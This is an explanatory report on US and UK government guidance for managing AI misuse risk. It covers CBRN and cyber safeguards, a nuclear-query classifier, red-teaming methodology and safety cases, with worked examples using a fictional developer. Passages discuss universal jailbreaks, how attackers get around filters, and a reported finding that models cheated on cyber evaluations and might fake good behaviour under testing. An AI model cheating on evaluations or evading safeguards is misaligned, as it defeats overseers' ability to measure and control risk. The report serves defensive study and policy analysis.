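A bigger trial would be more informative but hard to run. Tarn forecast that its model would raise a gang's success rate from 7% to 12%. Researchers would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. Few developers could put a thousand novices through weeks of laboratory work before each release, so most will probably keep relying on benchmarks and expert opinion, even though the trial suggests that a high benchmark score may not predict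 laboratory success.

### Choosing safeguards

In Appendix D, NIST matches safeguards to how much legitimate use a capability has. For reviewing scientific literature, which has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, a basic identity check with some monitoring may be enough. Laboratory assistance offers large benefits but could do serious harm, so a developer might require proof that the user works at a recognised institution. Help with spreading a harmful agent or evading security checks has almost no legitimate use, so NIST suggests blocking such requests or restricting access very tightly.

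NIST also discusses the limits of leaving data on viruses and toxins out of a model's training material. The model may work out some of what is missing from other areas of biology, and someone who steals the weights can train the model on the missing data. Leaving the data out also makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

NIST is fairly relaxed about the theft of model weights. It says user verification and basic access restrictions can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors, and that a developer may not need the highest security for its weights unless it has identified a well-resourced attacker. This is reasonable if a thief would keep the weights private, but publishing them would give unsophisticated actors the model too.

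Some protection has to come from organizations other than the AI developer. NIST suggests that developers work with firms that make DNA to order, collections that supply pathogen samples, and cloud laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. These organizations could refuse or report a suspicious order even if the model had already given its user harmful advice.

Appendix D also advises that a developer can usually publish its general method, broad categories of actor and a description of its expert panel. The developer should think carefully before publishing detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular attacks or any new route to harm it discovers. NIST warns that harmless-looking details can be dangerous in combination, and that export controls may restrict what a developer can share.

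The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which works on preventing pandemics and biological weapons, welcomed Appendix D as an "extensive addition" but asked NIST to recommend that developers study whether their mitigations work. This is a good suggestion, because NIST tells developers to predict how well each safeguard will work against different actors, and those predictions aren't very useful if nobody checks them. The center also wanted more emphasis on accidental harm. NIST generally excludes accidents from the guideline, though Appendix D briefly suggests considering harm by researchers who lack safety training.

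In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published its own taxonomy of biological safeguards, which can help a developer notice a type of safeguard it has overlooked. Appendix D probably gives a developer more to act on, because it connects safeguards to particular capabilities and users and covers the tests to run before choosing safeguards. But it doesn't specify how much protection is enough. Its guidance is to combine safeguards until the risk is "acceptable to the organization", so a developer with a high tolerance for risk could follow it and do very little.

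### Advice from 2024

NIST had published some advice on CBRN risk six months before Appendix D. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as NIST AI 600-1, lists twelve risks of generative AI and suggests actions for dealing with them. The first risk, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", covers easier access to dangerous information or design abilities related to these weapons "or other dangerous materials or agents", a phrase broad enough to include explosives.

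NIST cited research that found language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides. It added that making or using such weapons still requires expertise, materials and infrastructure. The research covered only the models available at the time, and NIST recommended continued monitoring.

NIST's suggested actions are short, but some are quite demanding. Before developing a highly capable model, an organisation should have a plan for testing the model's CBRN and cyber capabilities. It should also set minimum thresholds for approving a release, involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks, protect whistleblowers, and plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The later guideline, NIST AI 800-1, gives more detail on how to test a model but is vaguer about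 when to halt development or deployment.

NIST called the entry "CBRN Information" in its draft. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) objected that this category was too narrow, because a model that can design something new does more than pass on information. The final version addressed the objection, whether or not in response to the center's comment, by adding "or Capabilities" to the entry's title and discussing AI design tools in the text. The document is final, unlike NIST AI 800-1, whose January 2025 draft suggests that developers use the two together.

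The Department of Homeland Security's report on AI and chemical and biological threats gave more detail on what government should do. MeriTalk reported that the 24-page document was ready in late April 2024 but was not published until 21 June. Besides the training, data protection and thresholds already described, it recommended stronger credentials for access to high-risk scientific databases and customer checks for high-risk tools. According to FedScoop, it also suggested that biological laboratories appoint an official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", the point at which a design on a computer becomes a real substance.

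The department proposed a standard framework for AI developers, in which third parties would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. It wanted the government to support "granular release practices" for source code and model weights, which fall between keeping them secret and publishing everything. It noted that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development, though existing laws, such as those on trade and foreign investment, might help.

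The DHS report's recommendations were not enforceable. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office that wrote the report planned to "explore how to operationalize" its findings. Some of the recommendations resemble parts of the later NIST guideline, including outside testing, staged release and safe harbors for people who report problems, but NIST could have taken these ideas from other groups that were also proposing them. NIST moved in the opposite direction on risk thresholds when it dropped the practice covering them from its second draft.

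### Specialised chemical and biological models

Some of the AI models that might help most with designing a new pathogen or toxin are specialised models, which scientists train on chemical or biological data to design proteins, predict how molecules behave or assemble genomes. These models are often much smaller than a frontier model, and NIST AI 800-1 excludes them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a comment on the first draft, raised concerns about this omission.

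In October 2024, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) asked the public for information on five topics. The first two were how to assess these models and how to reduce the risk of misuse. It also asked what might happen when several models work together, for example if a language model operates a specialised model in an automated laboratory. The other two were how the models affect existing biosecurity measures and what research and cooperation the field needs.

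NIST's questions suggest that it did not yet know which of its usual methods would work. It asked whether benchmarks and red-teaming could be adapted to these models, and whether one method could cover different types of model. It also asked how to evaluate a model built for legitimate purposes that might produce a harmful design. A protein design tool may have no conversation in which to refuse a request, so the refusal training used for chatbots may not transfer.

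Comments on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's request for information closed on 3 December 2024, the date on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). NIST had said the answers might inform its approach to biosecurity, but its web notice *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), last updated in February 2025, reports no result. Six weeks after the deadline, NIST released the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, which noted that specialised models needed "additional considerations" but were out of scope.

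In its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium supported the second draft but asked NIST to describe the risks of specialised tools better and develop mitigations for them. NIST has a fair reason to treat these tools separately from general models, since they usually require different tests. Appendix D also covers part of the gap, because the capabilities it lists for testing include a general model's ability to operate specialised tools or guide a person through using them. But a scientist who already knows how to use a design tool doesn't need a general model's help, and neither Appendix D nor the main guideline applies to the tool itself.

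### Nuclear and radiological risk

NIST AI 800-1 mentions nuclear and radiological weapons in its introduction, so its general objectives apply to them. But Appendix D covers neither, which leaves developers without sample threat profiles, suggested tests or a ranking of capabilities for these weapons. Secrecy probably explains much of this omission for nuclear weapons.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave its advice privately. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to assess whether Claude could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the NNSA to share it with Anthropic's staff.

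Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, which labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts generated from the NNSA's examples. Some were concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right, and they repeated this process to improve the classifier.

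Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. This matters because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. If 100,000 people have innocent conversations on the subject and ten others are trying to build a weapon, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real cases.

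The test prompts may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final test included prompts that had already shaped the classifier, the results would overstate its accuracy. Real users are also less predictable. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some live traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

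Anthropic says the classifier performed well on live traffic and caught prompts from company red-teamers who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately concerning, whereas a determined user would try to sound like a student or an engineer. Anthropic has not given detection or false-alarm rates for real conversations.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier to protect nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. This is a good argument against the idea that Claude might recite a classified design, but a weaker one against the possibility that a model could help someone organise and understand public information, which is the concern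 NIST raised about chemical and biological weapons. The NNSA's red team may know which of these is closer to the truth, but its detailed findings are not public.

Public guidance covers radiological weapons the least of the four types. The Homeland Security report was mainly about chemical and biological threats, and the NIST AI 600-1 entry mentions radiological weapons without discussing them. Anthropic describes its classifier as a detector of nuclear weapons queries, but a dirty bomb doesn't require a nuclear weapon design. The classifier may catch some questions about radioactive sources, though Anthropic reports no separate results for them.

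Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, began reviewing its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Anthropic can run the existing classifier without the government's help, but it would need the NNSA to update the indicators or check new results against classified knowledge.

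## What does official guidance say about cyber misuse?

Appendix E of NIST AI 800-1 is the US government's main public advice to AI developers on cyber misuse. The twelve-page appendix, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, applies the guideline's objectives to the use of models to assist or carry out cyberattacks. The advice differs from the biological advice in Appendix D because a cyberattack happens mostly in software. Testers can therefore safely watch a model attempt the real task, but attackers can automate a technique and repeat it as often as they like. Defenders also need much the same help from a model as attackers do, so safeguards that block attackers tend to block defenders too.

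### Attackers and what a model offers them

NIST suggests that developers group attackers by motive and sophistication, as security companies already do, rather than try to predict what every hacker will do. The two main groups are hackers working for governments and criminals who want money. Within each group, some write their own tools and others use whatever is available. The most sophisticated use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. NIST also mentions people who sell zero-days, politically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who want to cause harm.

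For each group, the developer looks for bottlenecks that a model could remove. NIST describes three ways a model could increase the harm:

- Automation lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources, for example by having the model collect public information about targets.
- Attainment makes each attack more likely to succeed, because the attacker can use better techniques.
- Accessibility lets new people attack, for example if the model can coach a beginner through every stage.

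Automation may also change who gets attacked. A skilled criminal won't spend a week breaking into a village school that can pay only a small ransom, but might use a model to try a thousand such schools. NIST therefore suggests studying the economics of cybercrime to find targets that are currently not worth the effort. It also suggests studying past attacks. Several of the most expensive used worms, which are programs that spread on their own between computers.

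### Estimating the added risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that multiplying an event's harm by its likelihood works well for a single rare disaster but is harder to apply to common crimes. For these, a developer can start with published figures on what a type of attack already costs each year and estimate how much the model would add.

NIST gives the example of a model that automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then carry out 25% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If nothing else changes, the harm also rises by 25%, and that increase is the misuse risk.

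The same adjustment would improve the estimate by Tarn, the fictional developer worried about ransomware gangs. Tarn assumed 20 attacks on hospitals a year and forecast that its model would raise their success rate from 7% to 12%, which gave a marginal risk of $10 million. If the model also saved the gangs 20% of their time, they might make 25 attempts a year. Three would succeed, compared with 1.4 without the model, and the marginal risk would be $16 million.

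NIST warns that the relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The effect may be smaller because the extra targets are harder to break into than the first ones, or larger because cheaper attacks attract more attackers. NIST asks developers to correct for these effects where they can and to publish their methods and assumptions so that outside experts can criticise them.

### Testing cyber skills

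A developer can measure many cyber skills directly. It can plant flaws in a program and count how many the model finds, or build a "cyber range", an imitation network in which the model tries to spread from one machine to another without setting off alarms. Many tests use a "capture the flag" format, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can score these tests. NIST considers automated tests less mature for skills that involve deceiving people.

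Puzzles from human capture-the-flag competitions are also popular, but they are smaller and simpler than real systems, and their designers made sure that each has a solution. NIST therefore recommends them mainly for comparisons. If a new model does worse on them than models already available to the public, it probably won't be much better than those models at finding real flaws.

The developer also needs to know how reliable the model has to be for a given attack. An attacker working on their own copy of a program can try repeatedly, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries. Against a closely watched hospital network, the first failure might reveal the attacker. A test that allows one attempt could therefore understate the danger in the first case, and a test that allows twenty could overstate it in the second.

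NIST tells evaluators to give the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and to read the records of failed attempts to see why they failed. It also tells them to track how much computing power they use, because a model often does better with more time or more attempts. After release, thousands of people will look for ways to improve the model's performance, and NIST admits that no evaluation can reproduce all that work.

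### Attackers and defenders ask the same questions

Defenders and attackers both look for software flaws, whether to fix them or exploit them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of someone who poses as a program's developer and asks a model to find weaknesses in the code, supposedly to fix them. This request may be identical to one from the real developer. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening a harmful file, can look like ordinary business correspondence. An attacker can also request a malicious program in pieces that are each harmless on their own.

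Refusal is a worse safeguard for cyber than for biology because more biological capabilities have almost no legitimate use. Even a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, can help a defender prove the flaw is serious or check that a repair worked.

Suppose 1,000 people ask Tarn's model to look for flaws in hospital software, and ten of them are criminals. If Tarn refuses everyone, it stops the ten criminals but also turns away 990 people who might have fixed the flaws the criminals were looking for. Hospitals could end up less safe, especially if the criminals have another model to use.

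NIST says refusing overtly malicious requests may still be an important part of a developer's defences, but developers may need other measures. One is to require accounts and look for suspicious patterns over time, since a month of requests reveals more than a single request does. This helps, though a security researcher paid to break into systems may have much the same request history as a criminal.

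Another measure is to change the model's output for all users so that it is less useful to attackers. For example, a visible mark on an AI-generated video of a real person makes the video less convincing in a scam and does little harm to most honest uses. It is hard to think of an equivalent for computer code.

### Access for verified defenders

The most promising approach is to give different users different levels of access. If a developer can't tell from a request whether the user is an attacker, it can check who the user is. For models with strong cyber skills, NIST suggests a staged release that gives verified organisations the model first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

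Tarn could offer three levels of access. Anyone could get help with ordinary programming. Companies that prove they own a piece of software could ask the model to search it for flaws. After closer checks, a small number of security firms could use a version that also writes exploits. These firms would get the most dangerous help, but Tarn would know who they were and could watch their accounts closely.

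This works only if defenders use the head start. NIST points out that organisations are slow to adopt new defensive tools and install software patches. If half of the hospitals that still had a flaw installed the patch each month, one in eight would still be exposed after a three-month head start. Others may run software too old to patch, and no head start would help them. Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was.

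Identity checks can fail too, because they don't reveal what a person intends and a criminal may steal the account of someone who passed. Strict checks may also shut out defenders who lack an impressive employer, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. A developer that admits only large security companies will find vetting easier but will exclude many of the people who could fix software flaws.

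Graded access also depends on keeping the model's weights secret, which is harder in cyber because the people who want them may be professional hackers. Where theft of the weights would defeat the access controls, NIST advises developers to consider whether their security could stop the attackers in their own threat profiles, who may include governments. This is stricter than NIST's advice on biological risks, which makes sense because a lone person planning a biological attack probably couldn't steal the weights over the internet.

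### How well the advice suits stronger models

NIST published Appendix E in January 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. This self-assessment is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it means a developer now has to plan for the "highly cyber-capable" model that NIST discussed as one possibility among several.

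The advice on vetting users, securing model weights and updating defences is still sound, and matters more as models improve. NIST was also right to warn in 2025 that models acting as agents might carry out entire attacks by themselves, and to advise developers to test for this as well as for individual skills.

NIST's example of automation assumes a weaker model that does a fifth of the attacker's work. The same arithmetic gives twice as many attacks if the model does half the work, ten times as many at 90%, and a hundred times as many at 99%. Estimates become very sensitive to small errors as the model's share approaches 100%, since going from 98% to 99% doubles the number of attacks. If the model does all the work, the formula requires dividing by zero. The number of attacks then no longer depends on the attacker's time, and a developer would need to look at the cost of running the model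 and the number of targets instead.

The capture-the-flag comparisons have become much less useful for the leading developers. Like the comparisons between biology models, they can't reassure the developer of the most capable model. They also stop measuring improvement once a model can solve all the puzzles. NIST foresaw this problem and recommended tests on which models still had room to improve, though it noted that few existed for whole networks and complete attacks.

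UK AISI has since built a test of this kind, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Long attacks are hard to complete because each step is another chance to fail. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and can't retry, it will complete all 32 only about 19% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it will complete them about 72% of the time. A model that seems only slightly better on separate tasks may therefore be much better at a complete attack, so it is useful to test the whole sequence.

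Monitoring may also have to get faster. Appendix E recommends watching for suspicious patterns of use over longer periods, which works when attackers need weeks to prepare. At a NIST workshop described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that automated attacks may move too fast for human responders. A developer of a very capable model may need to interrupt a suspicious session immediately and investigate afterwards, even though this will sometimes interrupt an honest researcher.

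### The draft Cyber AI Profile

Some attackers will get help from AI however careful developers are, and their targets will have to defend themselves. NIST's advice for these organisations is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025. It adapts NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of 106 security outcomes, such as understanding which services an organisation depends on.

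The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as picking out the real threats among thousands of alerts. "Thwart" covers withstanding attacks by people who use AI. Its examples include realistic fake audio and video, malware that hides from antivirus software, and agents that carry out several phases of an attack on their own.

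Each outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area, where 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational". An outcome rated 3 may be less urgent but is not necessarily unimportant. For example, deciding how much risk the organisation will tolerate is rated 2 under Secure and Defend but 1 under Thwart, because new AI-enabled attacks may call for new limits. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that an organisation may need to change them to suit its circumstances.

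The Profile is meant for any organisation that uses AI, wants AI for its defences or needs to defend against AI-enabled attacks. Its examples include restaurants, insurers and power grids. It also includes AI developers, but mostly because they have systems to protect too. None of its three focus areas covers stopping a model's own users from misusing it. A hospital could use the Profile to prepare for an attack by the ransomware gang, but Tarn would still need Appendix E to decide what its model should do when the gang asks for help.

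The Profile is not finished. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May. In December 2025, NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026, according to *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025). In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows the order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in official documents.

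NIST's other recent work on AI and cybersecurity is mostly about problems related to misuse. In January 2026, CAISI asked for information on how to secure AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). The October 2026 practices on uninstructed AI agents leave out actions that an attacker directs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so they are not guidance on misuse.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and is considering a second part on harm from AI, including misuse. The second part would help organisations respond to misuse, but developers would still have to rely on the 2025 draft for advice on preventing it.

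## How can a developer show that its safeguards are sufficient?

A developer can show that its safeguards are sufficient by setting a limit on risk, measuring how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards, and arguing from that measurement that the risk stays below the limit. UK AISI has published two voluntary guides to doing this. The first, from February 2025, is a five-step method. The second, from May 2025, is an example of a complete argument, which some AISI staff wrote with outside researchers. The argument's main weakness is that it needs numbers nobody can measure well, such as how long attackers would keep trying.

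### UK AISI's five steps

The first step in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to state what the safeguards must achieve. Developers' usage policies usually list what users may not do, and UK AISI suggests turning these rules into requirements for the safeguards. A ban on using the model for cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. Tarn, the fictional developer, might require its safeguards to stop people with no hacking experience from getting help to shut down a hospital's network.

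Second, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use, which UK AISI divides into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, keep people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers from using the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working, for example through a process for fixing reported weaknesses. The method does not cover protection against theft of the model.

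The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards work. A developer can have a red team attack them together or one at a time. It can also run the model on existing sets of harmful requests, or use AI to search for weaknesses. A fixed set of requests is easy to test, but it mostly shows how the model handles those requests as worded, so red-teaming is probably better evidence about determined attackers. UK AISI wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

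Fourth, the developer plans regular checks after release, because safeguards that were sufficient at first may not remain so. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists outside developments that can change what users get from a model, including new software for building agents and new ways around safeguards.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for further checks justify concluding that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. UK AISI recommends asking outsiders to criticize this justification and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

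A template turns the method into a list of questions for developers to answer. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* calls the template "lightweight". The institute hoped that developers would adopt a standard way of testing safeguards and presenting the results. It also expected to update the guidance, but its list of red-team publications up to September 2026 shows no new edition.

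The five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to get past Tarn's filter. That might deter someone who is curious, but it is a small obstacle for someone who would save six months of work by using the model. Tarn can't interpret the 40 hours without knowing something about the people it wants to stop.

### Turning red-team time into risk

The example from May 2025 addresses this problem with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In a "control" case, the developer accepts that the model can give such help and argues that the safeguards keep attackers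 from getting it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a case of the second kind for an imaginary AI assistant that runs on its developer's servers. Three of the paper's six authors worked at UK AISI, and Clymer worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The case's top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from one class of risks above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold and chooses its unit, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

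The example deals with "novices", people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The example doesn't specify the type of harm, but some of its formulas and evidence refer to pathogens, so it is probably about biological weapons.

To measure the safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the stages of an attack. Members of a red team then try to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score between 0 for no help and 1 for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer records how many requests each member has got the assistant to fulfil after a given amount of time. These records show how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.

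Clymer and colleagues recommend testing some safeguards, such as account bans, separately. Red-teamers would have less time to look for weaknesses if the developer kept banning their accounts, so the developer leaves the accounts open and tells the red-teamers when it would have banned one. It then adds the time they would have needed to get a new account to the time they spent on the attack. A second red team measures how long getting a new account takes.

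The timing of repairs in the test also needs to reflect how quickly a real attacker could use the answers. If the developer repairs weaknesses once a day, a red-teamer who finds one could get answers to every request on the list before the next repair. A real attacker would have to act on each answer and couldn't use so many in a day. In the example, experts estimate that an attacker could use three answers a day, so during the test the developer makes repairs after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

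An "uplift model" then turns the time into risk. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to spend on it, and how much harm a success would do. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, both with no assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards. The safeguards enter through this formula:

time needed for r requests = r ÷ Q + E(r)

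Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per day if there were no safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get around the safeguards for r requests. Attackers with r answers have the same chance of success whether or not safeguards slowed them down, but with safeguards they get there later, and more of them will have given up. The risk that the assistant adds is then:

added risk = (attempts per year) × (harm per success) × (average chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − average chance with no assistant)

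The averages cover people with different amounts of patience. One printed formula almost certainly contains a mistake, because it calculates the risk with no assistant using the success rate of people who have the assistant without safeguards. Taken literally, this would mean that the assistant never adds any risk, however weak its safeguards are.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose 100 amateurs a year try to shut down a hospital network. Each needs 100 answers from Tarn's model and can use two a day, so the work would take 50 days if the model had no safeguards. Without the model, it would take 200 days. Each amateur who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and those who don't finish fail. A successful attack causes $20 million in harm.

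Tarn's red team finds that getting around the safeguards for all 100 requests takes 10 days, which brings the total to 60 days. Tarn improves the safeguards until getting around them takes 100 days, which raises the total to 150 days. Tarn's experts then estimate how many of the 100 amateurs would persist for each length of time.

| | Days needed | People who last that long | Successful attacks per year | Added risk per year |
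|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 4 | 0.4 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 50 | 40 | 4.0 | $72 million |
| Safeguards that cost 10 days | 60 | 34 | 3.4 | $60 million |
| Safeguards that cost 100 days | 150 | 8 | 0.8 | $8 million |

The original safeguards deter few attackers, because someone prepared to work for 50 days will usually work for 60. Making the safeguards take ten times as long to defeat reduces the added risk by 87%, from $60 million to $8 million. The whole attack then takes only two and a half times as long, but most attackers give up before finishing. If Tarn's limit for this threat is $10 million a year, it can release the model with the improved safeguards but not with the original ones.

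### Reopening the question after release

Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes three policies for the developer. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards while the assistant is available, perhaps by paying outsiders to report weaknesses. If the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as using "a continuous signal of risk", so the release decision always remains open to revision.

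Attackers can keep working during the month in which the developer makes repairs, so the developer has to forecast the risk at least a month ahead, assuming the safeguards suddenly stop working. The worst case is a "universal jailbreak", an easily repeated technique that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times. Novices started their attempts at random dates, and at a chosen point a universal jailbreak became available to all of them. The annual risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the novices still had work to do even with the assistant's full help, so a one-month response was fast enough. But the three months came from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, so a real developer would have to work out both for its own model.

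The delay could be shorter if some of Tarn's amateurs have already made progress when a jailbreak appears. Someone 75 days into a 150-day attempt has 50 of the 100 answers. If a universal jailbreak appears that day, the other 50 answers take 25 days instead of 75, and a repair after a month is too late. The simulation counts progress that people have already made. Tarn would have to do the same, and might find that it needed to respond within three weeks.

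The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This is doubtful, since news that a model will help with anything could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If the number of Tarn's amateurs doubled to 200, the added risk with failed safeguards would be $152 million a year instead of $72 million.

The spread of jailbreaks is a danger. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported many broadly effective jailbreaks in some leading models and none in others, so a developer can't assume that its safeguards are as strong as a competitor's.

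Clymer and colleagues reply that the developer should look for weaknesses wherever attackers would, pay people who report them, and restrict access if it can't fix them in time. This is a good answer for widely known weaknesses, because the developer will probably hear of them too. It is less good for those that a small group keeps secret, although these also help fewer attackers.

The plan also relies on the developer to carry it out. Restricting access could cost a company a lot of money, and the example cites the developer's own policy as evidence that it would do so in time. In an earlier article on safety cases, UK AISI wrote that a full case would also include arguments about the organisation, such as whether it has a good safety culture and properly trained staff. The 2025 example has no such argument.

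### Whether red-teamers resemble attackers

A red team that is better than real attackers at getting past safeguards will tend to overstate the risk, so it doesn't have to resemble them. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them a bonus for success. The contractors own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, in case they are bored or not trying.

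The red team also has some advantages over a real attacker. Its members have at least as much money and information as a novice would, and they can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs the answers in a particular order and may get stuck on an early one.

These measures are fairly convincing for novices but less so for skilled attackers, whom the example leaves out. To make the same argument about the ransomware gangs in its earlier threat profile, Tarn would have to hire people more skilled than those gangs.

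The safety case claims that red-team members are more competent on average than individual novices, but even novices could find weaknesses that the red team misses, because a released model has far more users than any red team has members. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a certain weakness, and each of 2,000 users has a 0.1% chance. The red team then has an 18% chance of finding it, while the chance that at least one user finds it is 86%. The safety case acknowledges this problem, which is one reason it calls for testing to continue after release.

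The red team's time is also hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a real exercise in which participants tried to get past a system of filters and reported their own hours. An attempt counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as a model without safeguards. People may misremember their hours or leave out time spent on ideas that failed, and in Tarn's case such an error would directly affect the estimate of risk.

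The requests might also be unrepresentative. Some are too dangerous to show a red team, so the developer may use safer substitutes. Clymer and colleagues say the developer should show that its safeguards respond the same way to both, for instance by training the model to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as it refuses the dangerous requests. They also say the developer should hide the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that those staff don't tune the safeguards to the test.

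A further claim is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users. Part of the evidence offered for this in 2025 was that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Developers should check that this still holds before relying on it. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test of skill is different from hiding a willingness to help attackers, but it is a reason to be less confident that tests show how a model normally behaves.

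### Where the uplift estimate comes from

Most of the numbers in the uplift model come from surveys of experts. Red-teaming can show that it takes 100 days to get around Tarn's safeguards, but not how many people would persist for that long, and researchers can't easily survey people who are planning attacks. Tarn's experts thought that eight of the 100 amateurs would persist for 150 days. If the true number is 12, the added risk is $16 million, which is over Tarn's limit.

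Capability tests give better evidence about what the model can do, but the developer also needs to know what people can do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely compare what people can do with and without the model. Even a study that makes this comparison may leave much unresolved, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

The uplift model also makes six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that all can be "made conservative", meaning the developer can adjust them so that errors overstate the risk. One assumption is that attackers will make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards. This could understate the risk, because attackers facing strong safeguards would probably save their effort for the most useful requests.

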